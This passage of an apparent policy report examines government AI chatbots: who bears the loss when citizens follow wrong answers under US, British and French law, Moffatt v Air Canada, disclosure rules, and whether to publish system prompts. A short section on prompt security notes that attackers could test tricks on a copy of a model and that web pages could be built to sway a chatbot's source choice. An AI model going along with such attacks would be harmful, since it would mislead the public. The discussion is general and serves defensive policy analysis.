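For a fair comparison, testers would put the same questions to telephone staff and the chatbot and mark both by the same rule. They would also have to count the people who never get an answer. On the IRS line for people who owe money, staff answered 31% of calls in the 2026 season, so 100 attempts to call would produce at most 31 right answers. GOV.UK Chat's figures imply about 79 right answers and nine wrong ones to 100 in-scope questions, all within seconds. Most people would probably prefer the chatbot on those numbers, but callers who fail to get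 through know they have no answer and can try again, while people who get a wrong answer from the chatbot have no particular reason to ask again.

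## Who bears the loss when a citizen follows a wrong answer?

Suppose a taxpayer asks an official chatbot whether she can deduct the cost of a business degree, and it wrongly says yes. She claims the deduction, and two years later the tax authority notices the error. She may owe the unpaid tax, interest on it, and a penalty.

*Exceptional Cases* (Cauble 2025) examines in detail a similar example from the law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky. Their taxpayer works for a large company and uses the IRS's scripted Interactive Tax Assistant. The tool's answer suggests that the cost is deductible and only afterward mentions that employees can no longer deduct education expenses. A chatbot that left out this last point would give the same wrong answer that our taxpayer received.

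If the degree cost $25,000 and she pays tax at 24%, the deduction saved her $6,000. Simple interest at 7% for two years adds $840. The usual American penalty for an error like this is 20% of the unpaid tax, or $1,200, which brings her bill to $8,040.

The chatbot caused only part of this loss. If it had answered correctly, she would still have paid the $6,000, but sooner. The interest is roughly the price of keeping the money for two years. The chatbot did cause the penalty, which she would not have faced if the answer had been correct.

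Her loss is larger if she enrolled only because she expected the deduction, since she has bought a degree she could not afford. Cauble notes that many people probably think about tax only when they file a return, after they have spent the money. But they can still suffer if they have made commitments they cannot easily undo and must suddenly find several thousand dollars.

### Why estoppel rarely works against the American government

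The taxpayer might argue estoppel, a legal rule that stops a party from going back on a statement that someone else has relied on. She would have to show that the government made a definite misstatement, that she reasonably relied on it, and that doing so left her worse off. This argument can succeed against a private company, but it hardly ever succeeds against the federal government.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), a nonprofit home health care provider had asked whether Medicare would reimburse salaries that a federal grant already covered. Travelers, the insurance company that handled its Medicare claims, said yes several times, always orally. The provider expanded, and its annual budget grew from about $200,000 to about $900,000. The government then demanded $71,480 back.

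The Court found that the provider had not met even the ordinary requirements for estoppel, because it had lost only money it should never have received and should have known that Travelers could relay policy questions but not settle them. The first objection would also apply to the taxpayer, who was never entitled to the $6,000.

The Court also distrusted the advice because it was oral. Written advice, it said, "requires its author to reflect about the nature of the advice" and lets others review it. A chatbot's answer is written, so the taxpayer can prove what it said if she saved a copy, but no official thought about it before she read it.

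Six years later, the U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight, received a disability pension and drove a school bus. He wanted to work overtime without losing the pension, so he asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn. The office described a rule that Congress had repealed four years earlier and gave him an outdated form that repeated it. He earned too much under the new rule and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. A chatbot that retrieved the old form would have given him the same wrong answer.

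Richmond lost because the Constitution allows the Treasury to pay out money only as Congress has authorized, and Congress had not authorized this payment. The Court reasoned that if officials' mistakes could override that limit, officials could in effect rewrite the law by giving wrong advice. Justice Stevens agreed that Richmond should lose but thought the constitutional argument was a "red herring". Congress had already funded the pension program, he wrote, and the dispute was about the rules for running it.

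The Richmond decision does not strictly settle our taxpayer's case, because she is resisting a bill rather than asking for a payment. The Court left open whether estoppel might succeed in some extreme case that involved no payment from the Treasury. But it observed that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed. The Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual 209. Estoppel*, now archived, states that no Supreme Court decision has upheld such a claim "in any circumstance".

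She could not sue for damages instead, because the federal law that lets people sue the government for its employees' wrongs excludes claims of misrepresentation, whether careless or deliberate.

Congress sometimes provides relief itself. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a woman lost retroactive benefits after a Social Security representative wrongly told her that she did not qualify. In 1989 Congress passed a law for people in her position. If misinformation from "any officer or employee" of the agency stops someone from applying for benefits, the agency must treat the person as having applied on the day they received the wrong answer, or when they became eligible if that was later. A voice bot is neither an officer nor an employee. Someone it misled could argue that staff had approved its scripted answers, but that argument would be harder to make if an LLM composed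 the answer.

### What American tax law forgives

Section 6404 of the U.S. Internal Revenue Code also uses the phrase "officer or employee." The IRS must cancel a penalty that results from such a person's wrong written advice if the taxpayer made a specific written request, gave adequate and accurate information, and reasonably relied on the reply. A question typed to an AI system might count as a written request, and the reply is certainly in writing. But the taxpayer would still have to persuade the IRS that an officer or employee had supplied it.

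She has a better chance with the general defense of "reasonable cause" and good faith. Cauble explains that relying on informal guidance can count in a taxpayer's favor but does not guarantee relief. In one case, the Tax Court rejected the defense from a lawyer who said he had followed the instructions on a tax form, though someone without legal training might do better. The IRS's internal manual also allows staff to waive penalties after wrong oral advice.

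The agency has made a firmer promise about the frequently asked questions (FAQs) on its website. The IRS's *General overview of taxpayer reliance on guidance* says that people who show they relied on an FAQ reasonably and in good faith will not face penalties that allow a reasonable-cause defense, even if the agency later changes the FAQ. This protection covers only penalties, not the tax itself. If an FAQ is wrong, "the law will control the taxpayer's tax liability", according to the notice reproduced in the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS addresses taxpayer reliance on FAQs*. The promise is about FAQs, though it would make sense to treat a chatbot's answers the same way.

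The $840 in interest is harder to avoid. The IRS can cancel interest that results from its own unreasonable errors or delays in certain administrative tasks, but only if the error or delay occurs after it has written to the taxpayer about the unpaid tax. The taxpayer here got her wrong answer two years before the IRS wrote to her. She would owe the tax and interest, $6,840, but would have a fair chance of avoiding the remaining $1,200.

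American law is also more forgiving about criminal punishment than about debts. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that a company prosecuted for pollution could argue that government regulations had misled it about what was a crime. That decision would not automatically protect the New York shop owner who stopped accepting cash, because she would face a civil fine, but fining her would be similarly unfair.

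### Simple answers to complicated law

Blank and Osofsky began writing about these tools in *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020) and expanded the argument into a book, *Automated Agencies* (2025). They use the word "simplexity" for explanations that make complicated law sound simple. Their earlier article, also titled *Automated Agencies* (2023), gives an example. According to the IRS tool, the cost of artificial teeth is a deductible medical expense. But the law generally excludes cosmetic work, so an aspiring model who replaces healthy teeth to look better could not deduct the cost.

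Simplexity is useful to most people, who have ordinary dental problems and don't want to read a statute, but it harms people with unusual problems, who may not know their problems are unusual.

The staff who ran these tools were very confident in them. One official told the professors that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", because the agency had approved all of it. Some thought users did not rely on the answers in practice, and one of them admitted that the tool had no general disclaimer that its answers were not binding.

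The professors mainly object that this creates two versions of the law. People who can pay for advice learn about the exceptions and the arguments in their favor, while everyone else gets the simple version, which does not bind the government. An answer that is too strict can be as costly as one that is too generous. In another of their examples, a student with a swimming scholarship answers the tool's questions and is told that she must pay tax on it, which may be wrong. She gets no bill or penalty, so she may never discover any mistake, or may discover it too late to amend her return.

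When a wrong answer is too generous to taxpayers, the people the IRS is more likely to audit are also more likely to bear the loss. Cauble cites evidence that audit rates differ between groups. In the 2017 tax year, the IRS audited 1% of returns that claimed the earned income tax credit, which helps low-paid workers, and 0.3% of other returns. One study estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

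Paying an adviser does not reliably avoid the problem, though. When Cauble asked 143 professional tax preparers which sources they would consult on a client's question, 85 mentioned informal IRS guidance or the IRS website. In an older study of returns from 1999 that claimed the same credit, the IRS corrected the credit on 51% of self-prepared returns and on 45% to 72% of returns by paid preparers, depending on the preparer's qualifications.

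Cauble also tested whether people understand the law the same way after using a tool as after reading a printed guide. She described a man with breathing problems who leaves a smoky city on his doctor's advice, and asked participants whether he could deduct the cost of the trip. Of the 176 people who read the IRS publication, 77% said no, compared with 53% of the 174 who worked through the tool's questions. The law on this point is unsettled, so neither answer was clearly right. But officials had defended their tools as consistent with their agencies' publications, and the two groups answered differently.

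### Would binding answers mean fewer answers?

Blank and Osofsky want to give users more protection, and how much depends on the kind of answer. If a tool gives everyone the same fixed statement, they would let users hold the agency to it. If the answer depends on what the user enters, it would protect the user only from penalties, because people can enter false or incomplete facts to get the answer they want. They would also let users download a record of the exchange, which the Interactive Tax Assistant did not offer before 2022.

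Even the stronger protection would only let people rely on statements "that do not conflict with formal law". That would help when the law is unclear and the agency later changes its mind, but it would not give our taxpayer a deduction that the law denies. Under the professors' proposals, she would still owe the $6,000.

Cauble questions how the professors divide the two kinds of guidance. The IRS tool offers fixed choices, so the agency can work out every possible answer in advance. She sees the tool as a publication "in disguise", and thinks that its personalized appearance, if anything, makes it more reasonable for users to rely on it. A generative chatbot is different because the agency cannot predict its answers. The chatbot would therefore fit poorly into the category that the professors would make binding, even when the user reveals no personal facts.

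American taxpayers can already get a nearly binding answer by requesting a letter ruling. They describe the whole transaction, explain the relevant law and pay a fee. They can generally rely on the reply, but not if they left out a relevant fact. Few people will do this before signing up for a course, but the procedure solves the problem of omitted facts, which a chatbot does not.

The Supreme Court gave the main argument against binding answers in Richmond's case. It warned that estoppel, which would hold the government to its wrong advice, "might create not more reliable advice, but less advice". It reasoned that agencies would publish less to limit their liability, and that people who could not afford private advice would lose the most. Similarly, a government that had to honor every answer from a chatbot could make it decline more questions.

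But the Court gave no figures to support this prediction, and its own opinion listed several laws, including ones on securities and consumer credit, in which Congress had protected people who relied on official advice. The prediction is also much weaker if the protection covers only penalties. The Treasury would then give up $1,200 that it would never have collected if the chatbot had been right. That seems a modest price for offering the service, and an agency worried about the cost would have a reason to improve the answers.

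### Britain: official promises and careless statements

In Britain the taxpayer could argue that she had a legitimate expectation, a doctrine that lets a court hold a public authority to its word if breaking it would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. The tax case MFK Underwriting (1990) set demanding conditions. The official statement must be clear, unambiguous and "devoid of relevant qualification". Someone who asks for a ruling must also disclose all the relevant facts and make plain that they want a considered answer and intend to rely on it.

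General guidance can create an expectation too. The UK Supreme Court accepted this in the Gaines-Cooper case (2011), about a tax booklet for people who move abroad. But the taxpayers lost because the booklet, read as a whole, did not contain the promise they claimed.

A chatbot user would struggle to meet these conditions, because GOV.UK Chat's warning about mistakes is a qualification and a one-line question rarely contains all the relevant facts. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), which collects the tax, could also say that it never gave the advice, since the Government Digital Service runs the chatbot. Richmond faced this objection in America, where an appeals board pointed out that he had asked the Navy and not the pension agency.

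Even a strong claim is expensive to bring. In HMRC v Noor (2013), a man said he had relied on wrong advice from an official telephone line about reclaiming value-added tax. The Upper Tribunal ruled that the ordinary tax tribunal had no power to consider his legitimate expectation. Such claims generally have to be brought in the High Court, normally within three months of the decision, and the legal costs could easily exceed our taxpayer's whole bill.

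Her other option would be to sue for negligent misstatement, which means seeking damages for careless words. English law has recognized such claims since Hedley Byrne v Heller (1964), in which an advertising agency lost money after a bank vouched for one of its clients. The person who gave the information must have taken responsibility for it, and the other person must have reasonably relied on it. Public bodies can be liable, as in Welton v North Cornwall District Council (1996), where the council had to compensate the owners of a guest house after its inspector told them to carry out costly building work that the law did not require.

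The inspector had visited the property and given the owners specific instructions. It would be harder to show that a government had taken responsibility for every answer its chatbot gave to a stranger. If the taxpayer won, damages would aim to put her where a correct answer would have left her. She might recover any penalty, and perhaps some of the interest, but not the tax. If she proved that she would never have enrolled, she might also claim for the cost of the degree.

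A taxpayer who follows a wrong official answer may not need to sue over the penalty. In Britain she does not have to pay a penalty for a mistake she made despite taking reasonable care, and a copy of the answer would help her show that she took care. She would normally still owe interest, although HMRC has some discretion to waive it when its own mistakes caused the delay.

### France protects trust in published guidance

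French law offers much stronger protection, at least for published guidance. Since 1959, taxpayers who follow the tax authority's published interpretation of a rule have been able to hold the authority to it, even if the interpretation is wrong. The authority can correct its guidance for the future, but it cannot demand more tax for the period when the taxpayer followed the old version. If the French authority had published guidance allowing our taxpayer to deduct the cost of her degree, she would owe no extra tax, and therefore no interest or penalty.

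A 2018 law extended a similar right to other subjects. People can rely on even a mistaken interpretation in ministerial documents on designated official websites until the administration changes it. But the right does not apply if it would affect a third party or interfere with rules that directly protect health, safety or the environment.

The exception for third parties is important because a state can forgive money that people owe to it, but should not forgive what they owe to each other. If New York had such a law, a restaurant that followed the chatbot's wrong answer about tips would still have to give its waiters their money.

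A generative chatbot's answer probably falls outside these French rules, because nobody publishes it as the administration's interpretation. French taxpayers can also ask the authority for a binding reply about their own situation, but they must give a full account of the facts, and the reply must come from officials. The taxpayer in our example would therefore be best protected if the chatbot led her to a published page containing the same mistake. The table uses the amounts from the American example, although each country calculates interest and penalties differently.

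| Legal system | Tax ($6,000) | Interest ($840) | Penalty ($1,200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Owed | Almost certainly owed | Possibly waived, if she relied on the answer reasonably and in good faith |
| Britain | Owed, unless she wins a difficult legitimate expectation claim | Normally owed | None if she took reasonable care |
| France, if published guidance contains the same error | Not owed | Not owed | Not owed |
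| France, if only the chatbot made the error | Probably owed | Probably owed | Good faith rules out the heaviest penalties |

France has bound itself in this way for more than 60 years and still publishes detailed tax guidance, which is some evidence against the American fear of "less advice". But officials write and check that guidance, so the French experience does not show that a government would keep offering a chatbot if it had to honor answers nobody had seen in advance.

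### Why Air Canada had to pay

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong answer is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). According to the ruling, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled, but linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept applications after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduced fare within a week of buying the first ticket, but did not get it.

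Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The link to the correct page did not excuse the airline, because customers had no reason to think that one part of the website was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

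The point about the website should apply to governments too. A public body that puts a chatbot on its own site can hardly claim that somebody else is speaking. The rest of the reasoning is harder to transfer. The tribunal based the airline's duty of care on its "commercial relationship" with a customer, and someone asking about tax is not buying anything from the tax authority. An airline can afford to honor a discount it did not mean to offer, but a tax authority may have no legal power to give one taxpayer a deduction that Parliament or Congress has denied to everyone.

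The airline also defended itself badly. It relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the tribunal could not consider whether they protected the airline. A government with a prominent disclaimer would probably submit it as evidence. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision that analyzed the problem "only rather superficially".

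The New York commissioner was overconfident in thinking that governments were safe from such claims, but he was nearly right under American federal law. A federal agency whose chatbot made the same mistake could invoke the ban on misrepresentation claims. Many people misled by a public chatbot would also lack Moffatt's two advantages, a claim small enough for a tribunal that requires no lawyer and a screenshot of the answer.

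### Can a service be trusted and disclaim its answers?

In Britain, a disclaimer can defeat a claim of legitimate expectation, because it qualifies the promise on which the claim relies. It can also defeat a negligence claim, as in Hedley Byrne, where a bank escaped liability because it had given a reference "without responsibility". Later laws, which treat government departments as businesses, let courts disregard unreasonable or unfair disclaimers. A court might therefore ask whether it was fair to expect users to check every answer, especially if the government had presented the chatbot as a quicker alternative to reading the guidance.

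In the United States, a disclaimer takes less away from the taxpayer because she could not have held the IRS to the answer anyway. But a notice intended to protect people from mistakes could still cost her $1,200 by weakening her argument against the penalty. That argument depends on whether her reliance on the answer was reasonable, and the IRS could reply that the screen had told her not to rely on it.

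Disclaimers also change behavior less than lawyers might hope. Lawsky, in *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect*, compares official tools to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that mostly turned people's remarks back into questions. Some users insisted that ELIZA understood them, even after its inventor explained that it did not. Lawsky expects people to mistake automated guidance for personal advice "even with abundant disclosures".

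If a government offers a chatbot as a way to find the right official page, it can honestly call the chatbot trustworthy and still tell people to check its answers. The two messages conflict when the government invites people to act on the chatbot's answers, as New York did.

Blank and Osofsky want agencies to say plainly whether an answer binds them and whether it protects users from penalties. The IRS's notice on FAQs already states both, and a tax chatbot could display a shorter version: "The law determines how much tax you owe. If you give us accurate facts and follow this answer in good faith, we will not penalize you for our mistake."

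## What must a government disclose about its chatbot?

Taxpayers can learn from a notice about penalties how far the government will honor a chatbot's answer. They may also want to know whether a person wrote the answer, which rule it is based on, and why a neighbor got a different answer to the same question last week. A government can disclose five things about its chatbot.

| What the government discloses | Example | What someone could do with it |
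|---|---|---|
| That a machine is speaking | "AI wrote this answer" | Treat it with more care, or ask for a person |
| The model and its supplier | "Claude Sonnet 4, made by Anthropic" | Look up the model's known weaknesses and find out who supplies it |
| The sources of the answer | A link to the page on repaying winter fuel payments | Compare the answer with the official rule |
| The instructions and guardrails | "Answer only from official guidance" | Learn what the chatbot must refuse, and object |
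| What has changed | "We switched to a new model on Tuesday" | Understand why Monday's answer was different |

Someone with a question about a pension mostly needs the label and the sources. The other three are more useful to journalists, auditors and advice groups, who can test the chatbot for everyone else. Lawmakers have concentrated on the label, which takes almost no effort to add.

### What the laws require

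The European Union's AI Act has required notices on chatbots since 2 August 2026. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, the provider of an AI system that deals directly with people must design it so that they know, by the start of their first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The provider is often the government itself. The Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, explains that a public authority counts as the provider if it has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A ministry that commissions a chatbot and puts its own name on it could therefore not leave the notice to the contractor.

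The provider can omit the notice if a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they were dealing with AI, though the Commission wants regulators to read this exception narrowly. The duty also covers only systems built for a genuine two-way exchange, not ones that just give automated responses. A European city with a keyword chatbot like Atlanta's might therefore not owe its residents any notice.

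Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect, though this does little for someone reading an answer on a phone. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest, including public services, must label it, unless a person has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, and someone takes editorial responsibility. A ministry would have to label a benefits page that it generated with AI and posted unread, but probably not a chatbot's reply to one person, since it is hard to call such a reply "published".

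The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, but did not change the date for chatbot notices. Systems already on the market got extra time only for the software-readable marks, until 2 December 2026.

The Commission published its final guidelines on Article 50 after the duties they explain took effect. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once every language version was ready. By November, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted. National regulators do most of the enforcement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of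 worldwide turnover, although each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined.

California's SB 896, passed in 2024, is narrower but requires more during the conversation. Its disclosure section, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*, applies when a state agency uses generative AI to communicate directly with someone about government services or benefits. The agency must display a disclaimer prominently throughout a chat, or say it at the start and end of a call. It must also explain how to contact a human employee. For a caller stuck with a phone bot, as John McGing was with Social Security's, that explanation would be more useful than the disclaimers.

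The California rule does not cover cities, scripted chatbots or general announcements. A bill introduced in February 2026 would extend it to everything a state agency tells the public with the help of generative AI, including press releases and social media posts, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2412* (2026). Nobody had registered support or opposition by April. Its author had a final committee hearing cancelled on 26 June, according to CalMatters' *AB 2412*, so the bill appears to have stalled.

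The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires government agencies to tell consumers that they are interacting with AI, even if this would be obvious to any reasonable person. The notice must be conspicuous and in plain language, but an agency may provide it through a link to a separate page, which many people will never open.

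The Texas law also defines a consumer as a resident acting for themselves or their household, and excludes anyone acting in a commercial or employment context. The New York shop owner who asked about refusing cash would therefore have had no right to a notice in Texas, and a waiter asking about his tips might not have one either. Only the state attorney general can enforce the rule, and an agency has 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand a description of the system's data, performance measures, known limitations and safeguards. An outside tester would want the same information, but the agency gives it to the attorney general.

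### Public records of AI systems

Britain's main rule requires a public record about the chatbot instead of a notice inside it. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template that public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools, with a short summary for the general public and a longer section for specialists. The guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), covers any tool that interacts directly with the public and gives a council's website chatbot as an example. But councils don't have to complete a record. According to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the standard is mandatory for government departments and for arm's-length bodies that deliver public services or deal directly with the public, and only recommended for other public bodies.

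The number of records has grown quickly. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* counted just over 70 in May 2025, and *Document type*, a technical index of GOV.UK pages, listed 155 in June 2026. By the end of 2025, departments had published records for all the tools they had identified by March 2025, but this does not cover tools identified later or those of arm's-length bodies.

In its record for GOV.UK Chat under the standard, DSIT names Anthropic as the supplier, describes the company's role and gives the exact version of the model. It also identifies the separate Amazon model that converts text into embeddings. None of the laws in Europe, California or Texas requires this much detail.

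In June 2026, a month after the government launched the chatbot for everyone with the app, the record still described a four-week test for at most 2,000 users, who would then lose access. Readers could not tell whether the chatbot still used the model named there. The ATRS guidance estimates that most teams need only three to five hours to write a record once they have the information, so workload is a poor excuse for not updating one.

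The standard also suits tools that make decisions better than tools that give advice. Its template has a field for appeals, where DSIT wrote that the tool makes no decisions and only summarizes guidance. That is accurate, but it leaves someone who acted on a wrong summary with no way to complain.

American federal agencies list their uses of AI in public inventories. These help researchers find out which systems exist, but someone typing a question into a chatbot isn't shown the inventory. The entries can also lack detail, as the Government Accountability Office found at the IRS.

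| Rule | A machine is speaking | Model and supplier | Sources of each answer | Instructions and guardrails | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, unless obvious | No | No | No | No |
| California SB 896 | Yes, throughout a chat | No | No | No | No |
| Texas HB 149 | Yes, even if obvious | No | No | No public disclosure | No |
| UK ATRS | In a public record, not in the chat | Yes | Only the general data sources | In outline | Only when the body revises its record |
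| US federal inventories | In a public list, not in the chat | Not consistently | No | No | Only when the agency revises its list |

None of these rules requires a link to the official page, so the column for sources is empty. This is the most surprising gap, because the link is the only one of the five disclosures that lets an ordinary user check whether an answer is right.

### How GOV.UK Chat does it

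GOV.UK Chat provides source links with every answer. New users also see three screens before they can ask a question, according to the Government Digital Service's August 2026 design post. One explains what the chatbot is for, another warns that AI can make mistakes and encourages people to check the sources, and the last explains how the service uses their conversations and asks for consent.

The pilot version on the website opened with three messages about the technology and its possible inaccuracy. The app had less room, so the designers condensed these into one. They also removed the chatbot's avatar and used color and contrast to distinguish its messages from the user's. People in the tests said the chatbot felt more capable than they had expected of a government chatbot, so the team tried not to overstate what it could do.

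The public guidance page, *About GOV.UK Chat*, calls the chatbot experimental and explains what a hallucination is. It says the chatbot uses the same LLM as Anthropic's Claude but doesn't specify the version. To learn the version, readers have to find the transparency record, which may be out of date.

These disclosures are better than any of the laws requires, but some of the wording is too reassuring. The design post refers to the "small, unavoidable risk" of inaccuracy, although about one answer in ten fell short in the government's own tests. The guidance page states that the chatbot "only uses GOV.UK guidance". DSIT's record more cautiously describes a request to the model to ignore its training data, and that request may not always work.

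The warning about hallucinations also prepares people for invented facts, but the misleading answer about the heating payment contained none and instead left out a condition. A more useful warning would be "This answer may leave out conditions that apply to you", perhaps with the income limit shown beside the link.

GOV.UK Chat's guidance page lists dated changes to the page itself, but not to the chatbot. A complete list of changes to the chatbot would be impractically long, because its index is updated whenever a department publishes or revises a GOV.UK page. Changes to the model, the system prompt and the guardrails should be much rarer, and the service could list those with their dates. Such changes can have large effects. In the Icelandic tests, a small change in setup determined whether the model cited the national broadcaster at all.

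### Do labels and warnings change what people do?

The Commission hopes that notices will help people "calibrate their trust" in what they read. Calibrating trust is harder than lowering it. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and a notice makes people disregard one answer in five at random. They avoid two wrong answers but lose 18 right ones. If the notice instead leads them to check the source for one answer in five, they keep the right answers and may catch two of the wrong ones. A study that measures only whether a notice reduces trust would not distinguish between these outcomes.

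Experience with chatbots gives some reason to doubt that a general warning is enough. Some users in GOV.UK Chat's first private pilot dismissed the risk of error, and some people who used ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, ignored its inventor's explanations. But nobody in either case compared people who saw a warning with similar people who did not, so we can't tell how much the warnings helped.

Officials have claimed benefits for disclosure without enough evidence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected California's labels to promote trust and help people identify hallucinations quickly, but its analysis cites no test of either effect. A label might just as easily reduce trust, which would be good if the chatbot is unreliable. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service analyzed its published transparency records to see how well they increased public understanding and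 trust. Its summary of progress gives no results. Analyzing the records can show whether they are clear and complete, but researchers would also have to question readers to learn whether the records affect trust.

The service could test its warnings by showing randomly chosen users either the present warning or a more specific one, then counting how many in each group open a source link. Suppose 20% do so now and the new warning raises that to 25%. By a standard calculation, the service would need about 1,100 users in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. More than 7,800 people had used the chatbot before its official launch, so it should have enough users for the test.

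Besides counting clicks, testers should ask a sample of users what they believe the rule is, because a person can open a page and misread it. The warning has failed if the pensioner opens the link and still thinks no repayment is due.

### Should governments publish system prompts?

A system prompt can tell a chatbot which subjects to refuse, which sources to prefer and how to handle awkward questions. Outsiders can often obtain and challenge the manuals that human staff work from, and publishing a chatbot's prompt would let them do the same with its instructions. New York's chatbot, for example, recommended itself for professional business advice even though its own page carried a disclaimer. If the prompt had been public, readers could have checked whether it mentioned the disclaimer. The case for publication is even stronger where the instructions might be political, as with America.gov,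 whose users cannot see them.

DSIT's record for GOV.UK Chat describes the guardrails in general terms but omits the prompt. Officials have three main reasons to be cautious, and the ATRS guidance discusses a version of each.

Security is the most serious reason to withhold a chatbot's exact instructions. Someone who has them can test attacks on a copy of the same model until one works. The guidance states that "obscurity is a weak cyber security defence", and that if publishing basic information about a tool makes it unsafe, the tool probably has weaknesses that need fixing anyway. That reasoning is sound for ordinary software, where a programmer can usually fix a weakness once someone finds it, but it is weaker for an LLM. According to DSIT's record, the AI Security Institute and a separate security check both found GOV.UK Chat resilient, but noted that nobody can guarantee it will resist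 every attempt to trick it.

The damage from a successful trick depends on what the chatbot can do. GOV.UK Chat explains public guidance and cannot see anyone's records, so an attacker would mostly gain an embarrassing screenshot. An attacker could do much more harm with a chatbot that can change someone's address or submit a benefit claim, so its operator would have a better reason to keep some instructions private.

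Manipulation is a separate worry, in which people use the system as intended but adjust their behavior to get the result they want. The guidance gives the example of a fraudster who learns what triggers a warning and avoids it. This worry hardly applies to a chatbot that only explains rules, since it doesn't judge the person asking. Knowing that it favors current guidance over old news releases doesn't help anyone cheat. The risk is greater for a chatbot that searches the open web, because campaigners or companies could design pages to fit its published criteria for choosing sources.

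Suppliers may also object that disclosure would reveal their intellectual property. The ATRS avoids most such disputes by asking only for general information, and its guidance suggests going through the questions one by one with a reluctant supplier. A full prompt is more specific than anything the template asks for, but it is separate from the model, and the government may have written much of it. According to DSIT, Anthropic gave GOV.UK Chat's developers advice and engineering support, while the government runs the software that handles each question. If a contractor will write the prompt, the government can insist, before signing the contract, on the right to publish it.

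Publishing a chatbot's prompt shows what the operator asked for, but the model may do something else. Iceland's service instructed its model to prefer a list of trusted websites, yet most of its citations were to sources not on it. Someone who read only that instruction would have trusted the sources far too much. A prompt can also look neutral while the documents the model draws on are slanted.

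On balance, a government should publish the main prompt of a chatbot that only gives information, with a date on each version. It could withhold the parts that describe specific attacks. Similarly, the ATRS guidance recommends publishing a transparency record with some fields removed and a brief explanation, rather than publishing no record.

### Why records law fits badly

Freedom of information laws let people ask a public body for information it has recorded. They work well for an ordinary web page, because everyone saw the same text and the body can usually find the old version. They should also work for a chatbot's contracts, test results and prompts, subject to the usual exemptions.

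A chatbot's answers are harder to disclose because each one exists only in a single conversation. If a journalist asked what GOV.UK Chat had told people about heating payments in May, staff could search the stored conversations. But people tell a chatbot about their debts, illnesses and immigration problems, and staff would have to remove these details before releasing anything. Asking the chatbot again might not reproduce the original answers, because its wording can vary and the model might have changed. British law also does not oblige a public body to create information it doesn't already hold.

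The person who asked the question has a better claim to the record of the conversation. Under DSIT's privacy notice, users can request a copy of their personal data, and GOV.UK Chat deletes conversations after 12 months. New York kept most of its chatbot's data for no more than 30 days. Even a year is short for a tax problem. The taxpayer who wrongly deducted the cost of her degree heard from the tax authority two years later, a year after GOV.UK Chat would have deleted such a conversation.

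She might have deleted her own copy much earlier, because the official guidance page recommends clearing old chats before asking about something new, to make the answers more accurate. The page mentions that users will then lose access to their previous questions and answers. The service still keeps the conversation for the rest of the 12 months, so she could request it if she knew that and acted in time.

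Keeping every conversation for longer would help in disputes, but it would also leave the government with more records of people's private troubles. It would be safer to let users download a dated copy, including the links and the model version, and to offer it before they clear a chat. Until governments offer this, users can take a screenshot, as Jake Moffatt did with Air Canada's chatbot, though few will think to do so while the answer still looks right.

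## What may a government put in its own news feed?

People who use a chatbot at least choose what to ask, but in an official feed the government also chooses the subjects and can leave out whatever embarrasses it.

The White House launched its app on 27 March 2026. Atomic Computer's *Security Analysis of the Official White House iOS App* lists five tabs: Home, News, Live, Social and Explore. The news tab carries White House press releases, and the social tab shows posts from the president and the White House. Users can also turn on alerts, watch speeches live or report suspected crimes to Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations. A button labeled "text President Trump" opens a message prefilled with "Greatest President Ever!", and sending it signs the user up for more alerts.

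The app reportedly cost $1.4 million (Udinmwen, 2026, *US Federal devices now run software linked to a company*). The research firm Sensor Tower estimates that it was downloaded about 700,000 times in its first week, and The White House (2026) advertises more than two million downloads. Downloads don't show how many people keep reading, and the audience for at least one feature looks small. In September the app began carrying Trump TV, a round-the-clock video stream that also runs on YouTube. *Trump TV is live. Here's what it's actually showing* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the stream had about 8,500 viewers in its first hour and 1,200 the next afternoon.

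### What the app shows and leaves out

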